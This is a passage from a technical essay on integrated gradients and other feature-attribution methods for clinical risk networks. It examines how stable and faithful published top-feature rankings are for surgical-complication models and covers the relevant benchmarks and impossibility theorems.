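| Sepsis | Heart rate, 0.045 | Primary procedure, 0.039 | Surgeon specialty, 0.028 | Attending surgeon, 0.019 |
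| Acute kidney injury | Creatinine, 0.034 | Primary procedure, 0.032 | Surgeon specialty, 0.032 | Urea nitrogen, 0.020 |
| Venous thromboembolism | Primary procedure, 0.044 | Heart rate, 0.036 | Prothrombin time, 0.033 | ZIP code, 0.023 |
| Death in hospital | Primary procedure, 0.039 | Anaesthetic gas concentration, 0.035 | Blood oxygen, 0.032 | Surgery type, 0.021 |

They aggregated the scores over the test set but don't state the rule they used. They probably averaged absolute values, because all 90 scores are positive and, with an average-patient baseline, a signed mean would cancel much of the effect of an ordinary measurement. If so, creatinine's first place means it moved the kidney-injury output a lot, up or down.

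Some of the leads are much larger than others. For wound complications, the primary procedure's score is 50% higher than the second feature's. For kidney injury, the top five scores are 0.034, 0.032, 0.032, 0.030 and 0.030. Rounding alone could put creatinine's lead over the primary procedure anywhere from 0.001 to 0.003. Shickel and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the network's accuracy by resampling the test data 1,000 times, but the table of features has none.

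Only 25 different features fill the 90 places. The six variables with embeddings account for 33 places: primary procedure is in all nine lists, surgery type in six, the operating room and ZIP code in five each, and the surgeon and the surgeon's specialty in four each. If the names of vital signs refer to the operating-room signals, those signals account for another 44 places. Laboratory tests account for nine and the duration of surgery for four. Age is not in any of the lists, including the one for death.

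### Why the surgeon and operating room rank so high

One explanation is that these variables help predict complications. Shickel and colleagues point out that wound complications depend mainly on the type of surgery and how contaminated the wound is, so the procedure would be expected to rank near the top. The surgeon's identity was the top feature for kidney injury in Ren and colleagues' tree-based models, even though those models had no zero embedding as a reference. But adding the surgeon's identity left the models' accuracy nearly unchanged, so other inputs probably contained much of the same information.

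The zero baseline could also produce high ranks. Suppose three surgeons have equal numbers of patients and their embeddings add 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 to the logit compared with an embedding of zeros. The surgeon feature's mean absolute score is 0.5, mostly because all three embeddings add at least 0.4, but replacing one surgeon with another changes the logit by at most 0.2.

Suppose a laboratory test adds 0.2 to the logit per standard deviation. If its values follow a bell curve, its mean absolute score is about 0.16, well below the surgeon's. If we keep the same network and patients but use the average surgeon as the baseline, the three surgeons score −0.1, 0 and +0.1, for a mean absolute score of 0.07, and the laboratory test ranks higher.

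The rule for combining inputs within a feature may also contribute. If the vital signs come from the operating room, embedded variables and operating-room signals fill 77 of the 90 places. Each of these features enters the network as many numbers, so adding up absolute values within a feature would favour them. A real advantage from detailed data would produce the same pattern.

To separate these explanations, the developers could rank the features again with the same network and test patients, but use a sample of real patients as baselines instead of zeros. If the surgeon and operating room fell sharply in the ranking, the zero baseline would explain much of their original position. In a second run, the developers could return to the zero baseline and change only how they add up the inputs within each feature.

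If the variables stayed near the top in both runs, the network would probably be using them. To test whether they also improve its predictions, the developers could retrain it without them and compare accuracy. Neither test would show what a surgeon's name or a ZIP code stands in for.

### Why the lists overlap

The lists for sepsis and wound complications share seven features, including all six embedded variables. The lists for a long intensive-care stay and cardiovascular complications also share seven. Common causes in the patient could produce this overlap, but so could the network and the outcome definitions.

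Some outcomes occur together almost by definition. A patient who needs a ventilator for more than 48 hours will usually spend more than 48 hours in intensive care, so a feature that predicts the first will tend to predict the second.

The network's shared layers may also cause the same feature to rank high in several lists. If the primary procedure strongly influences the preoperative summary, it can affect every head, even where a separate network would have relied on other features. The heads also share a baseline, so a constant stored in an embedding can raise the same feature in several lists.

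Shickel and colleagues also trained nine single-outcome networks. Running IG on these would show how much of the overlap comes from sharing layers. Any remaining overlap could come from the data, the outcome definitions or the use of the same baseline.

### Equally accurate models with opposite rankings

When two features rise and fall together, a network can put more weight on either one. Systolic pressure is the peak pressure during a heartbeat, and mean arterial pressure is the average over the whole beat. Suppose both are standardised and have a correlation of 0.95. One model subtracts $0.7s + 0.3m$ from the logit, where $s$ is systolic and $m$ is mean pressure, and another subtracts $0.3s + 0.7m$.

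The two logits differ by $0.4(s - m)$, which has a standard deviation of only 0.13. For a patient with a 10% risk, a difference of that size would raise the estimate to about 11%. The models would have nearly the same accuracy on a test set, yet systolic pressure has a mean absolute score of 0.56 in the first and 0.24 in the second, and these scores are reversed for mean pressure.

Grouping the two features as "blood pressure" removes the disagreement. If the developer adds their signed scores for each patient and then averages the absolute values of the sums, the group scores 0.79 in both models. Adding the two features' separate averages instead would give 0.80 here, but could greatly overstate the score of a group whose features' scores cancel.

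Grouping related features could also change the published lists. For a long intensive-care stay, systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure score 0.048, 0.040 and 0.025. If these are mean absolute scores, their combined score could be as high as 0.113, above the 0.068 for peak inspiratory pressure. For kidney injury, the primary procedure, surgeon specialty, attending surgeon and surgery type all describe the planned operation and who performs it. Together they could score up to 0.122, compared with 0.034 for creatinine, which may rank first only because the developers divided information about the operation among four features.

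### What happens when developers retrain a network

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training cases. A number called the random seed determines these choices. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

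D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed in choices such as the random seed, then used stress tests to probe behaviour that an ordinary accuracy test misses. Some stress tests compare groups of patients, some use data from a different setting, and others alter one part of an input and record how the prediction changes. Models with the same test accuracy behaved differently under stress in every application they studied, including prediction from health records. These results concern predictions, not feature rankings, but models that respond differently when an input changes are unlikely to have identical attribution scores.

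Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) found in *Instability in Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Deep Learning* that retraining health-record models on the same data noticeably changed individual patients' predictions, while overall accuracy stayed stable. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2022) found in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that similarly accurate models are also inconsistent in their feature attributions.

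The two versions of the Florida network also suggest that the top places can change. In 2020, the missingness indicator for body mass index ranked near the top for most complications, but body mass index is in none of the nine lists from 2023. Shickel and colleagues call its absence from the wound list unexpected. The architecture and the cohort also changed, so the comparison can't show how much a new random seed alone would have changed the rankings.

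A feature can keep its rank across seeds without being medically relevant. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. If the marks predict cancer throughout the training data, networks trained from different seeds will probably all learn to use them, and the marks will hold a similar rank each time.

### An impossibility theorem for feature rankings

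Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, argue that no ranking can meet three conditions at once when features are correlated:

- It puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution scores do.
- It stays the same for every model that the training process could produce.
- It decides the order of every pair, with no ties.

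They call the third condition completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness of IG scores.

The two blood-pressure models are enough for the proof. A ranking without ties must put either systolic or mean pressure first, so a single ranking for both models contradicts the scores of one of them. The argument works for any attribution method, provided two models order the features differently.

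The theorem is sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on how often training produces such pairs of models. Caraker and colleagues write that ranking a correlated pair "reduces to a coin flip". That holds if the features are interchangeable and training treats them alike, but their own experiments show that correlation alone isn't enough. In a breast cancer dataset, the order of two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 flipped in 48% of comparisons. The order of another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, flipped in 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. In a loan dataset, all three correlated pairs kept their order.

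The largest experiment covered 77 public datasets, with 20 XGBoost models trained on each. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of the models. A dataset counts even if its only unstable pair is near the bottom of the ranking, so the 68% is not the chance that a top-ten list is wrong. Datasets with more features also have more pairs, and the proportion rose from 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features to 93% for the rest. A separate count covers nine "healthcare-related" datasets, but one of them is about software defects.

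The evidence on neural networks comes from Caraker and colleagues, who trained 20 small networks on the same breast cancer dataset of 569 cases and ranked the features with Kernel SHAP. Of 435 pairs of features, 87% changed order in more than 10% of comparisons, compared with 37% for XGBoost. Kernel SHAP's random sampling can also change the order, so they ran it 20 times on one fixed network. Only 11% of pairs changed order in more than 10% of those comparisons, which suggests that retraining caused most of the instability.

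However, each new seed in the main experiments also changed which cases were in the training and test sets. When Caraker and colleagues kept both sets fixed for XGBoost, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102. They didn't test IG or a network trained on tens of thousands of patients, so their percentages can't be applied to the Florida lists.

They propose training many models and averaging each feature's scores. With 25 models, flips fell below 1% in simulated data, but the most unstable pair in the breast cancer data still flipped 29.8% of the time. They report no flips with 50 models, but they trained only 50 for this test, so there was probably no different 50-model average to compare against.

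Averaging also changes what the ranking describes. An average over 25 networks shows which features networks trained this way tend to rely on, and it can put creatinine first even if the one network a hospital uses relies more on the procedure. To explain that network's predictions, the hospital needs the scores from that network alone.

Caraker and colleagues had a computer check 305 of the theorems and lemmas in their preprint, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but not that the assumptions fit hospital data. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that methods with both completeness, meaning that the scores add up, and linearity are limited in what they can reveal about a model's behaviour. The preprint wrongly describes this as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, although IG has both.

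### How to test and report the order

A developer can start by grouping features by their correlations and medical meaning, before looking at the ranking. Grouping afterwards makes it easy to choose the groups that give the most appealing list. For the Florida network, sensible groups would include the three blood pressures, the variables that describe the operation, and the tests of kidney function.

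The next step is to retrain the network with several random seeds while keeping the data, settings, baseline and combination rule the same. Suppose five networks give these scores for kidney injury. The first row uses the published values, and the others are invented.

| Network | Creatinine | Primary procedure | Urea nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
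| 3 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| Mean | 0.0328 | 0.0326 | 0.0200 |

Creatinine leads in three networks and the procedure in two. The average difference is 0.0002, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.004 to +0.005, so the data don't support putting either feature first. Their position above urea nitrogen is much firmer because both score higher than it in all five networks.

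Caraker and colleagues recommend a test that divides the average difference by its standard error and treats a result above 1.96 as a sign that the order is stable. But the standard error shrinks as the developer trains more models. With 25 models, a result of 1.96 means the average difference is only 0.39 of the standard deviation between models. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 35% of single models would reverse the order. The test only checks whether the average order is reliable, so the developer should also report how many of the models produce that order.

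The ranking can also depend on which patients happen to be in the test set, and resampling them shows how much. The developer draws a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recomputes the ranking, perhaps 1,000 times. In the Florida data, the developer should draw patients rather than operations, because some of the 17,621 patients had more than one of the 20,293 test operations.

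With so many patients, intervals from this step alone can be misleadingly narrow. If creatinine's absolute scores had a standard deviation of 0.04 across patients, the standard error of their mean would be only about 0.0003. A lead of 0.002 would look reliable even if it disappeared in the next network trained. For the intervals to include the effect of the training data, the developer has to resample the training patients as well and train a new network on each sample.

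Shickel and colleagues repeated each prediction 100 times with random parts of their network switched off. Computing the ranking in the same way would give a rough first indication of its stability, with less computation than retraining. But all 100 versions share one set of trained weights, so this check can't replace retraining.

The published list should give each feature's score with an interval, the range of ranks it held across networks, and the proportion of networks in which it reached the top ten. Features whose order isn't clear should share a place. In the invented example, creatinine and the primary procedure would both be ranked "1–2", with urea nitrogen third. The deployed network's scores belong in a separate column, because they explain the predictions doctors will see.

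## Testing whether the scores reflect the model

A ranking can stay the same every time a network is retrained and still misdescribe the network. For example, a program that always listed the features in alphabetical order would give the same ranking every time. Developers test whether attribution scores reflect what a network computes by changing the inputs or the network itself and checking whether the output and the scores respond as they should.

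### Why medical sense is not enough

Researchers often defend a top-ten list by pointing out that doctors would expect the features on it. This makes the list plausible, but not necessarily faithful to the model. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who define plausibility as how far an explanation convinces a reader. They argue that researchers can evaluate faithfulness without human judgement, but not plausibility.

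Suppose a kidney-injury network ignores the creatinine value and relies on the indicator for whether creatinine was measured. A faithful attribution program would rank the indicator first, which would look odd to a kidney specialist but expose a weakness in the model. A ranking with the value first would look right to the specialist, so a developer who let the specialist choose between programs would keep a faulty one that produced it.

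In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) show the same problem with real data from Australian hospital wards. They applied explanation methods to models that predict a "red flag" alert in the next eight hours. The hospital's system records which vital sign triggers each alert, so they could check whether the top-scoring feature came from that vital sign. They checked only the alerts that the models had predicted correctly.

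For a neural network, the top feature matched the trigger in 69% of cases with SHAP and 73% with deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output back through the layers. For an XGBoost model explained with SHAP, it matched in 48% of cases. In 37% of the XGBoost cases, however, the top feature was an administrative one, such as length of stay, which can't trigger an alert. Excluding such cases raised the match rate to 75–80% across the methods.

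If the XGBoost model did rely on length of stay, SHAP correctly ranked it first, but the comparison counted this as a miss. The percentages therefore measure how well a model and its explanation together predict the trigger, which could be useful on a ward, but they don't measure faithfulness. The journal version, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (2024), reports agreement of 0.47 to 0.8 and concludes that the explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide treatment, though they may help developers find faults in a model. Neither version tested IG.

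### Deleting features

The most common faithfulness test deletes features and measures how far the prediction falls. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) traces its two usual measures to ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text models. If $p$ is the predicted probability, they are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{all features}) - p(\text{top features deleted})$$

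$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{all features}) - p(\text{only top features kept})$$

A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on the top features, and low sufficiency, because those features alone nearly reproduce it.

To work through a test, we can add age ($a$) and sodium ($s$) to the earlier kidney-injury model:

$$F = -3 + 1.0c + 0.5h + 0.8ch + 0.4a + 0.1s$$

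The patient has a creatinine of 2 and a value of 1 for every other feature, so her logit is 1.6 and her predicted risk is 83%. With a baseline of zeros, IG gives creatinine 2.8, heart rate 1.3, age 0.4 and sodium 0.1. Deleting a feature here means replacing it with its average, 0. The table compares IG's top feature with two other choices.

| Feature ranked first | Risk after deleting it | Comprehensiveness | Risk with only it kept | Sufficiency |
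|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 12% | 0.71 | 27% | 0.56 |
| Heart rate | 38% | 0.45 | 8% | 0.76 |
| Age | 77% | 0.06 | 7% | 0.76 |

Creatinine does best on both measures. Its sufficiency is still poor because keeping creatinine without a fast heart rate removes the interaction between them. Keeping the top two features gives a risk of 75% and improves sufficiency to 0.08. Results depend on how many features a developer deletes, so a paper should report several cut-offs.

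The test can reveal that a ranking misses an important feature, but it doesn't detect other faults. It uses only the order of the scores, so scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1 would get the same result as IG's if they ranked the features in the same order. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) proposes a measure that also depends on the sizes of the scores. It treats an explanation as a simple model and counts how often that model's output is close to the network's for slightly altered versions of the patient's data.

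Duplicated information can also make the deletion test misleading, as in the earlier example of the capped sum. Deleting one of two interchangeable laboratory results leaves the output unchanged, so a ranking that correctly puts that result first gets a comprehensiveness score of zero. Deleting both changes the output, which shows that they matter.

The deletion test also can't reveal a poor choice of baseline if it replaces features with that same baseline. The earlier patient's creatinine was already average, so replacing it with the average doesn't change the model's output. That result is consistent with creatinine's score of zero, however strongly the model responds to creatinine.

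### Randomising the weights

An attribution method should give different scores for a trained network and one with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers by replacing the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative slopes, produced almost the same picture throughout, so it could not have been explaining what the network had learned.

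The result for IG was mixed. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in several blocks of layers. The rank correlation between the old and new scores stayed high when they took absolute values, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and IG's maps still showed the shape of the handwritten digit in the input.

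Sundararajan and Taly, two of IG's inventors, had already responded to an earlier version of this work in *A Note about* (2018). They point out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, like the baseline, so they score zero for any network. These shared zeros inflate the correlation. Among the remaining pixels, the correlation of absolute scores fell to about 0.4, the same as when they multiplied one image by two sets of random numbers and compared the results. They say the experiment had not shown the method to be untrustworthy, but that their reply doesn't show it to be trustworthy either.

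The remaining correlation comes from the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the IG formula, which has the same effect in a health record. Suppose a patient's creatinine is three standard deviations from the baseline and her sodium is half a standard deviation away. An untrained linear model with random weights of similar size will, on average, give creatinine an absolute score six times sodium's.

A developer can check for this by computing a top-ten list for an untrained copy of the network. If the surgeon's embedding ranks high there too, its place in the published list may be partly due to the 64 numbers that represent it.

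Later studies gave reasons to rely less on this test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes on tasks designed to control for this. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that attribution maps made of pure noise score very well, because two noisy maps are unlikely to resemble each other. They also found that guided backpropagation clearly beat IG when they covered parts of an image and measured the change in output. Randomising the weights can detect scores that ignore what the network learned, but it is a poor way to choose between methods that respond to the weights.

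### Planting a feature and retraining without the top ones

A developer can test an attribution method on a task built to have a known answer, since nobody knows the correct scores for a real clinical network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and the attribution maps highlighted that object.

A developer could add an invented yes-or-no field to a copy of the health-record training data and rewrite the outcome so that it matches this field 90% of the time. After training a network on the altered data, the developer would flip the field to confirm that the prediction changes, then check whether IG ranks the field first. A failure would show that IG can miss a strong signal. A success is less informative about the hospital's own network, which has different weights and may rely on subtler patterns. Planting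 a more complex pattern, such as low blood pressure followed by a fast heart rate, would make the test harder.

*OpenXAI* (2022) uses logistic regression models, whose weights are visible, to test attribution methods on data that include diabetes and heart-disease records. This kind of test requires deciding what the correct attributions are. For example, creatinine can have the largest weight in the model, but IG correctly gives it zero attribution when the patient's value equals the baseline's.

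Another test, remove and retrain, comes from Hooker and colleagues. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) explains that the developer removes the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and trains a new classifier on the rest. If the scores identified the important pixels, accuracy should fall sharply. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, reports that many popular methods did no better than random in this test, and that how the methods ranked varied by dataset.

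An attribution method can fail the remove-and-retrain test even when its scores are faithful. If a network relies on systolic blood pressure and the developer removes that feature, the retrained network can use mean pressure instead and lose almost no accuracy. This is because the test measures whether a feature holds information that the other features lack, while faithful scores describe what the original network uses.

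### The PyHealth benchmark

Fan and colleagues published the most relevant comparison for clinical networks in March 2026, with code in PyHealth, an open-source library. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The inputs were diagnosis codes and laboratory results with their timing.

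The study trained three networks for each of three tasks, giving nine model–task pairs. The networks were a transformer, the recurrent StageNet, and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet. The datasets ranged from 137,778 to 220,853 samples, but the study explained only about 1,000 randomly selected samples because some of the methods are slow.

The combined score multiplies the two deletion measures, comprehensiveness and one minus sufficiency. In the worked example, the score is 0.31 for creatinine, 0.11 for heart rate and 0.02 for age. The table shows how often each method beat a random ranking and how often it beat integrated gradients.

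| Method | Beat random ranking | Beat IG |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | n/a |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

LIME fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the patient's record. GIM adjusts gradients to account for parts of a network that compensate when another part changes. Gradient-weighted attention, a method by Chefer and colleagues, combines a network's attention weights with their gradients, so it works only for the six pairs that have attention layers.

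IG beat LIME in all nine pairs and SHAP in seven, and when it did not come first, it was close to the leader. Its record against the random ranking is hard to attribute to chance. If IG were no better than the random ranking and the pairs were independent, it would win all nine about once in 500 tries. The pairs share a database and three tasks, so the true probability is higher. The attention method's four wins out of six are much weaker evidence, since an equally good method would win at least four about a third of the time.

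Some of the networks also predicted poorly. The transformer's accuracy for length of stay was 24%, compared with 58–59% for the other two networks. An explanation can be faithful to a poor model, but a hospital would have no reason to use that model. Fan and colleagues don't state what value replaces a deleted feature, although the results may depend on it.

They estimate that explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality dataset would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. They describe IG as 36% faster than LIME, which would be about 41 hours if they mean it takes 36% less time. They describe the attention method as about 15 times faster than IG. Based on these estimates, they judge SHAP computationally infeasible and extend that judgment to LIME.

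The 300 hours works out at about eight seconds per patient, though, which a doctor could wait for. SHAP would take just over two hours to rank features using a random sample of 1,000 patients. In this benchmark, SHAP's lower faithfulness is a stronger reason than its speed to prefer IG for a single patient.

Fan and colleagues say that two earlier benchmarks cover different tasks but do not compare methods across combinations of model and task. One is BenchXAI, which Metsch and Hauschild published in 2025 for several types of biomedical data, and the other is a study by Brankovic and colleagues. Such combinations matter because, across Fan and colleagues' nine pairs of model and task, all three of DeepLIFT's losses to the random ranking involved networks with attention.

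### When methods disagree

Developers who run several attribution methods on one prediction often get different lists of top features. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 of them had often run into this problem. The researchers then compared six methods, including IG, on data about criminal defendants, loans, news articles and photographs.

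On a dataset with seven features, IG consistently agreed with gradient times input and disagreed with the plain gradient. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. In 86% of responses in a separate user study, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to settle a disagreement.

When a clinical model has few features, top-feature lists can overlap substantially by chance. Krishna and colleagues compared top-five lists on the seven-feature dataset, where any two lists must share at least three features and two random lists would share 71% of their entries on average.

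Agreement also falls quickly further down the ranking. In the Australian ward data, Brankovic and colleagues found the same top feature across all methods and five training runs in 84% of cases, but the same top two in only 20% and the same top three in under 3%. They compared different models as well as different explanation methods, so some of the disagreement may come from real differences between the models.

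*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical text when it compared five methods, not including IG. The two most similar, SHAP and LIME, had an average overlap of 0.31 (shared words divided by all the words on either list). For two lists of ten, that is about five words in common.

Disagreement between methods that measure different things doesn't show that any explanation is incorrect, though Brankovic and colleagues infer from such variability that at least some must be. For the patient in the worked example, the slope of the logit is 1.8 for creatinine and 2.1 for heart rate, so the plain gradient ranks heart rate first. IG ranks creatinine first, with 2.8 against 1.3. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of a small change from her current values, while IG divides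 the difference between her and the average patient among the features. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is right usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

Disagreement is more worrying when two programs are supposed to compute the same quantity, such as two approximations of the same Shapley values. When the quantities differ, a developer should first decide which one the clinician is asking about. Averaging the lists would produce a ranking that measures none of them.

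### Deletion and impossible patients

The main objection to deletion tests is that they create patient records unlike any in the training data. Someone with failing kidneys usually has high creatinine and high urea nitrogen. Replacing only the creatinine with its average gives a combination that is rare in the training data. The network may then give a lower output either because it relied on creatinine or because it behaves erratically on unusual records. Binder and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with images, where covering a region produces an outlier.

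One partial solution for images is to cover the region being tested with a blurred copy of the original, which looks more natural than a blank patch. For a health record, the equivalent is to replace the patient's creatinine value with one drawn from real patients who are otherwise similar. But patients with high urea nitrogen tend to have high creatinine too, so the replacement would often be close to the original and the prediction would hardly change, even if the network used only creatinine. Deleting related lab tests as a group avoids this problem, but it can't distinguish between the tests in the group.

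Retraining the network on records with deleted features brings those records into its training distribution, but the test then applies to a different network. Medical codes are easier to delete realistically, because removing one diagnosis from a long history often leaves a record that a real patient could have, unless other codes, such as those for the drugs that treat the disease, still imply the diagnosis.

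When a deletion test replaces values with their averages, beating a random ranking is only partial evidence that a method has found features the model relies on. The random ranking also creates unrealistic patients, but it mostly deletes ordinary values, which hardly changes the record, while any method that favours unusual values makes large changes. A stricter comparison would rank features by their distance from the replacement value, without using the network.

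Passing a deletion test shows that the highlighted inputs affect this network's output when they are deleted in the way the developer chose. A paper should therefore state the replacement value and report the result for a comparison ranking. In the worked example, deleting creatinine lowers the risk from 83% to 12%, while deleting one feature at random lowers it to 52% on average. But creatinine is also this patient's most unusual value, so ranking features only by how unusual their values are would have done just as well. To show that IG's gradients add anything, the developer would have to include patients whose most unusual value has little effect on the prediction.

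## What a ranking leaves out about the model's reasoning

A clinician may be unable to say how a model uses creatinine even when its attribution scores pass every test of faithfulness. Sundararajan and colleagues did not address interactions between features or the network's logic, and they wrote that "many unanswered questions" remained about a network's behaviour.

### Three rules behind one pair of scores

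Three different models give the patient in the two-feature example the same logit and the same IG scores, 2.8 for creatinine and 1.3 for heart rate. The first is the original model with its interaction, $F = -3 + 1.0c + 0.5h + 0.8ch$. The second is the additive model, $F = -3 + 1.4c + 1.3h$. The third is a threshold model, which adds to $-3 + 1.3h$ a creatinine term that rises from 0 to 2.8 between creatinine values of 1.4 and 1.5 and is constant elsewhere.

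The models' outputs differ once the creatinine value changes. The table shows how much the patient's logit changes when creatinine falls from 2 and her heart rate stays the same.

| Model | Creatinine falls to 1.6 | Falls to 1 | Falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | −0.56 | −1.4 | −2.8 |
| Interaction | −0.72 | −1.8 | −3.6 |
| Threshold | 0 | −2.8 | −2.8 |

A surgeon who sees a score of 2.8 can't tell whether a modest fall in creatinine would lower the predicted risk a little or not at all.

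Scores from more patients can help distinguish the three models. For a patient with a creatinine of 1 and a heart rate of 1, the additive model gives scores of 1.4 and 1.3, the interaction model 1.4 and 0.9, and the threshold model 0 and 1.3. If a developer plots each patient's creatinine score against their creatinine value, a threshold will show up as a step. A top-ten list hides this step because it averages the creatinine scores into one number.

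### Scores that mislead about small changes

A feature's score can also have the opposite sign to the effect of a small change in that feature. Suppose a model's logit depends on a single feature, $x$, with a baseline of 0 and a patient value of 2. The logit rises from 0 at a slope of 2 until it reaches 3 at $x = 1.5$, then falls at a slope of 1 to 2.5 at the patient's value. IG therefore gives the feature a score of +2.5, yet a small increase in $x$ from the patient's value would lower the predicted risk.

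A kidney-injury model could learn a curve like this for creatinine, because patients with the highest values may already be on dialysis and their records may rarely list a new kidney injury.

In another model, the logit rises at a slope of 2 until $x$ reaches 1, then falls at the same rate, returning to 0 at the patient's value of 2. The feature's score is 0, the same as for a feature the model doesn't use. But the model is quite sensitive to it, since raising $x$ by 0.1 would lower the logit by 0.2.

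In both cases IG has correctly computed the difference in output between the patient and the baseline. The mistake is using that difference to predict the effect of a small change in the patient's value.

Two ReLU units are enough to produce either curve. The curve that peaks at 1.5 is $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1.5)$, and the other is $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$.

### Why no rule for reading the scores can fix this

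*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some questions, no rule for interpreting the scores will work, including rules such as trusting only large ones. The result covers any attribution method, including IG and SHAP, whose scores add up to the change in output (completeness) and whose scores for a sum of models equal the sum of each model's scores (linearity).

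In a model without interactions, these two properties and the rule that an ignored feature scores zero together determine every score. Each feature's score is the amount its own part of the output changes between the baseline value and the patient's value. The shape of the curve between those two values doesn't affect the score.

In their theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. The reader applies a rule to the attribution scores to answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether the output rises or falls when creatinine rises slightly from the patient's current value. They judge the rule by its chance of being correct when the output rises and its chance of being correct when the output falls, each calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. A coin toss gets 50% on both, for a sum of 100%, and they show that no rule based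 on the scores can guarantee a higher sum.

With one feature, a straight line that rises at a slope of 1.25 from the baseline to the patient has a score of +2.5, the same as the falling curve. If a reader who sees +2.5 answers "rising" with a probability of 80%, the answer will be right 80% of the time for the line and 20% of the time for the curve. Changing that probability would reduce the errors on one model and increase them equally on the other. The same argument holds for any score, because a flexible model can have any slope near the patient and still produce that score by bending on the way to the baseline.

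The construction needs a class of models that can bend in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues call such classes "moderately rich" and say neural networks easily qualify. The baseline must also lie outside the range of values the question is about, so that the curve has room to bend. With a baseline of 1.9 instead of 0, the first curve's score would be −0.1, which correctly shows that the output is falling. But a baseline that close to the patient's value would be useless for explaining why her risk is higher than average.

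The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues applies to a single fixed network with exact scores, and to a feature that is correlated with nothing else. A separate theorem by Caraker and colleagues concerns several models that rank correlated features differently.

### How this fits with good deletion results

IG beat a random ranking in all nine comparisons in the PyHealth benchmark. This is compatible with the proof that IG can be no better than guessing, because the two results concern different questions. If a feature doesn't interact with others, resetting it to the baseline changes the output by exactly its IG score. In the first one-feature example, replacing the patient's value of 2 with 0 lowers the logit by 2.5, which matches the score of +2.5. A deletion test that uses the same baseline therefore measures something close to what IG was designed to measure.

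The theorem also describes the worst model in a class, while a benchmark uses models trained on real data. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, ran deletion tests on five kinds of network that predict death, readmission and long stays from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They replaced each highlighted reading with the patient's closest reading in time of the same variable, and averaged the change in the prediction over different numbers of replaced readings. The average change was 0.031 to 0.067 for readings highlighted by IG, depending on the network, and 0.002 to 0.007 for readings chosen at random.

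Such replacements are often small, so the result suggests that IG can find readings that a trained network is sensitive to, even near the patient's own values. The result doesn't show that a positive score means a higher value would raise the risk.

The sign of a score tends to mislead more often when a model's curves bend more. Suppose a feature's curve between baseline and patient has several equal segments, with slopes drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. With one segment, the sign of the average slope always matches the sign of the slope at the patient's value. With two segments it matches 75% of the time, with four 67%, and with ten 60%. Under these assumptions, the score is better than chance but still a poor guide to the effect of small changes when the curve bends often. The sign may still tend to be right in the models that developers train, even though the theorem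 rules out a guarantee for every model.

### What defenders of attribution can reply

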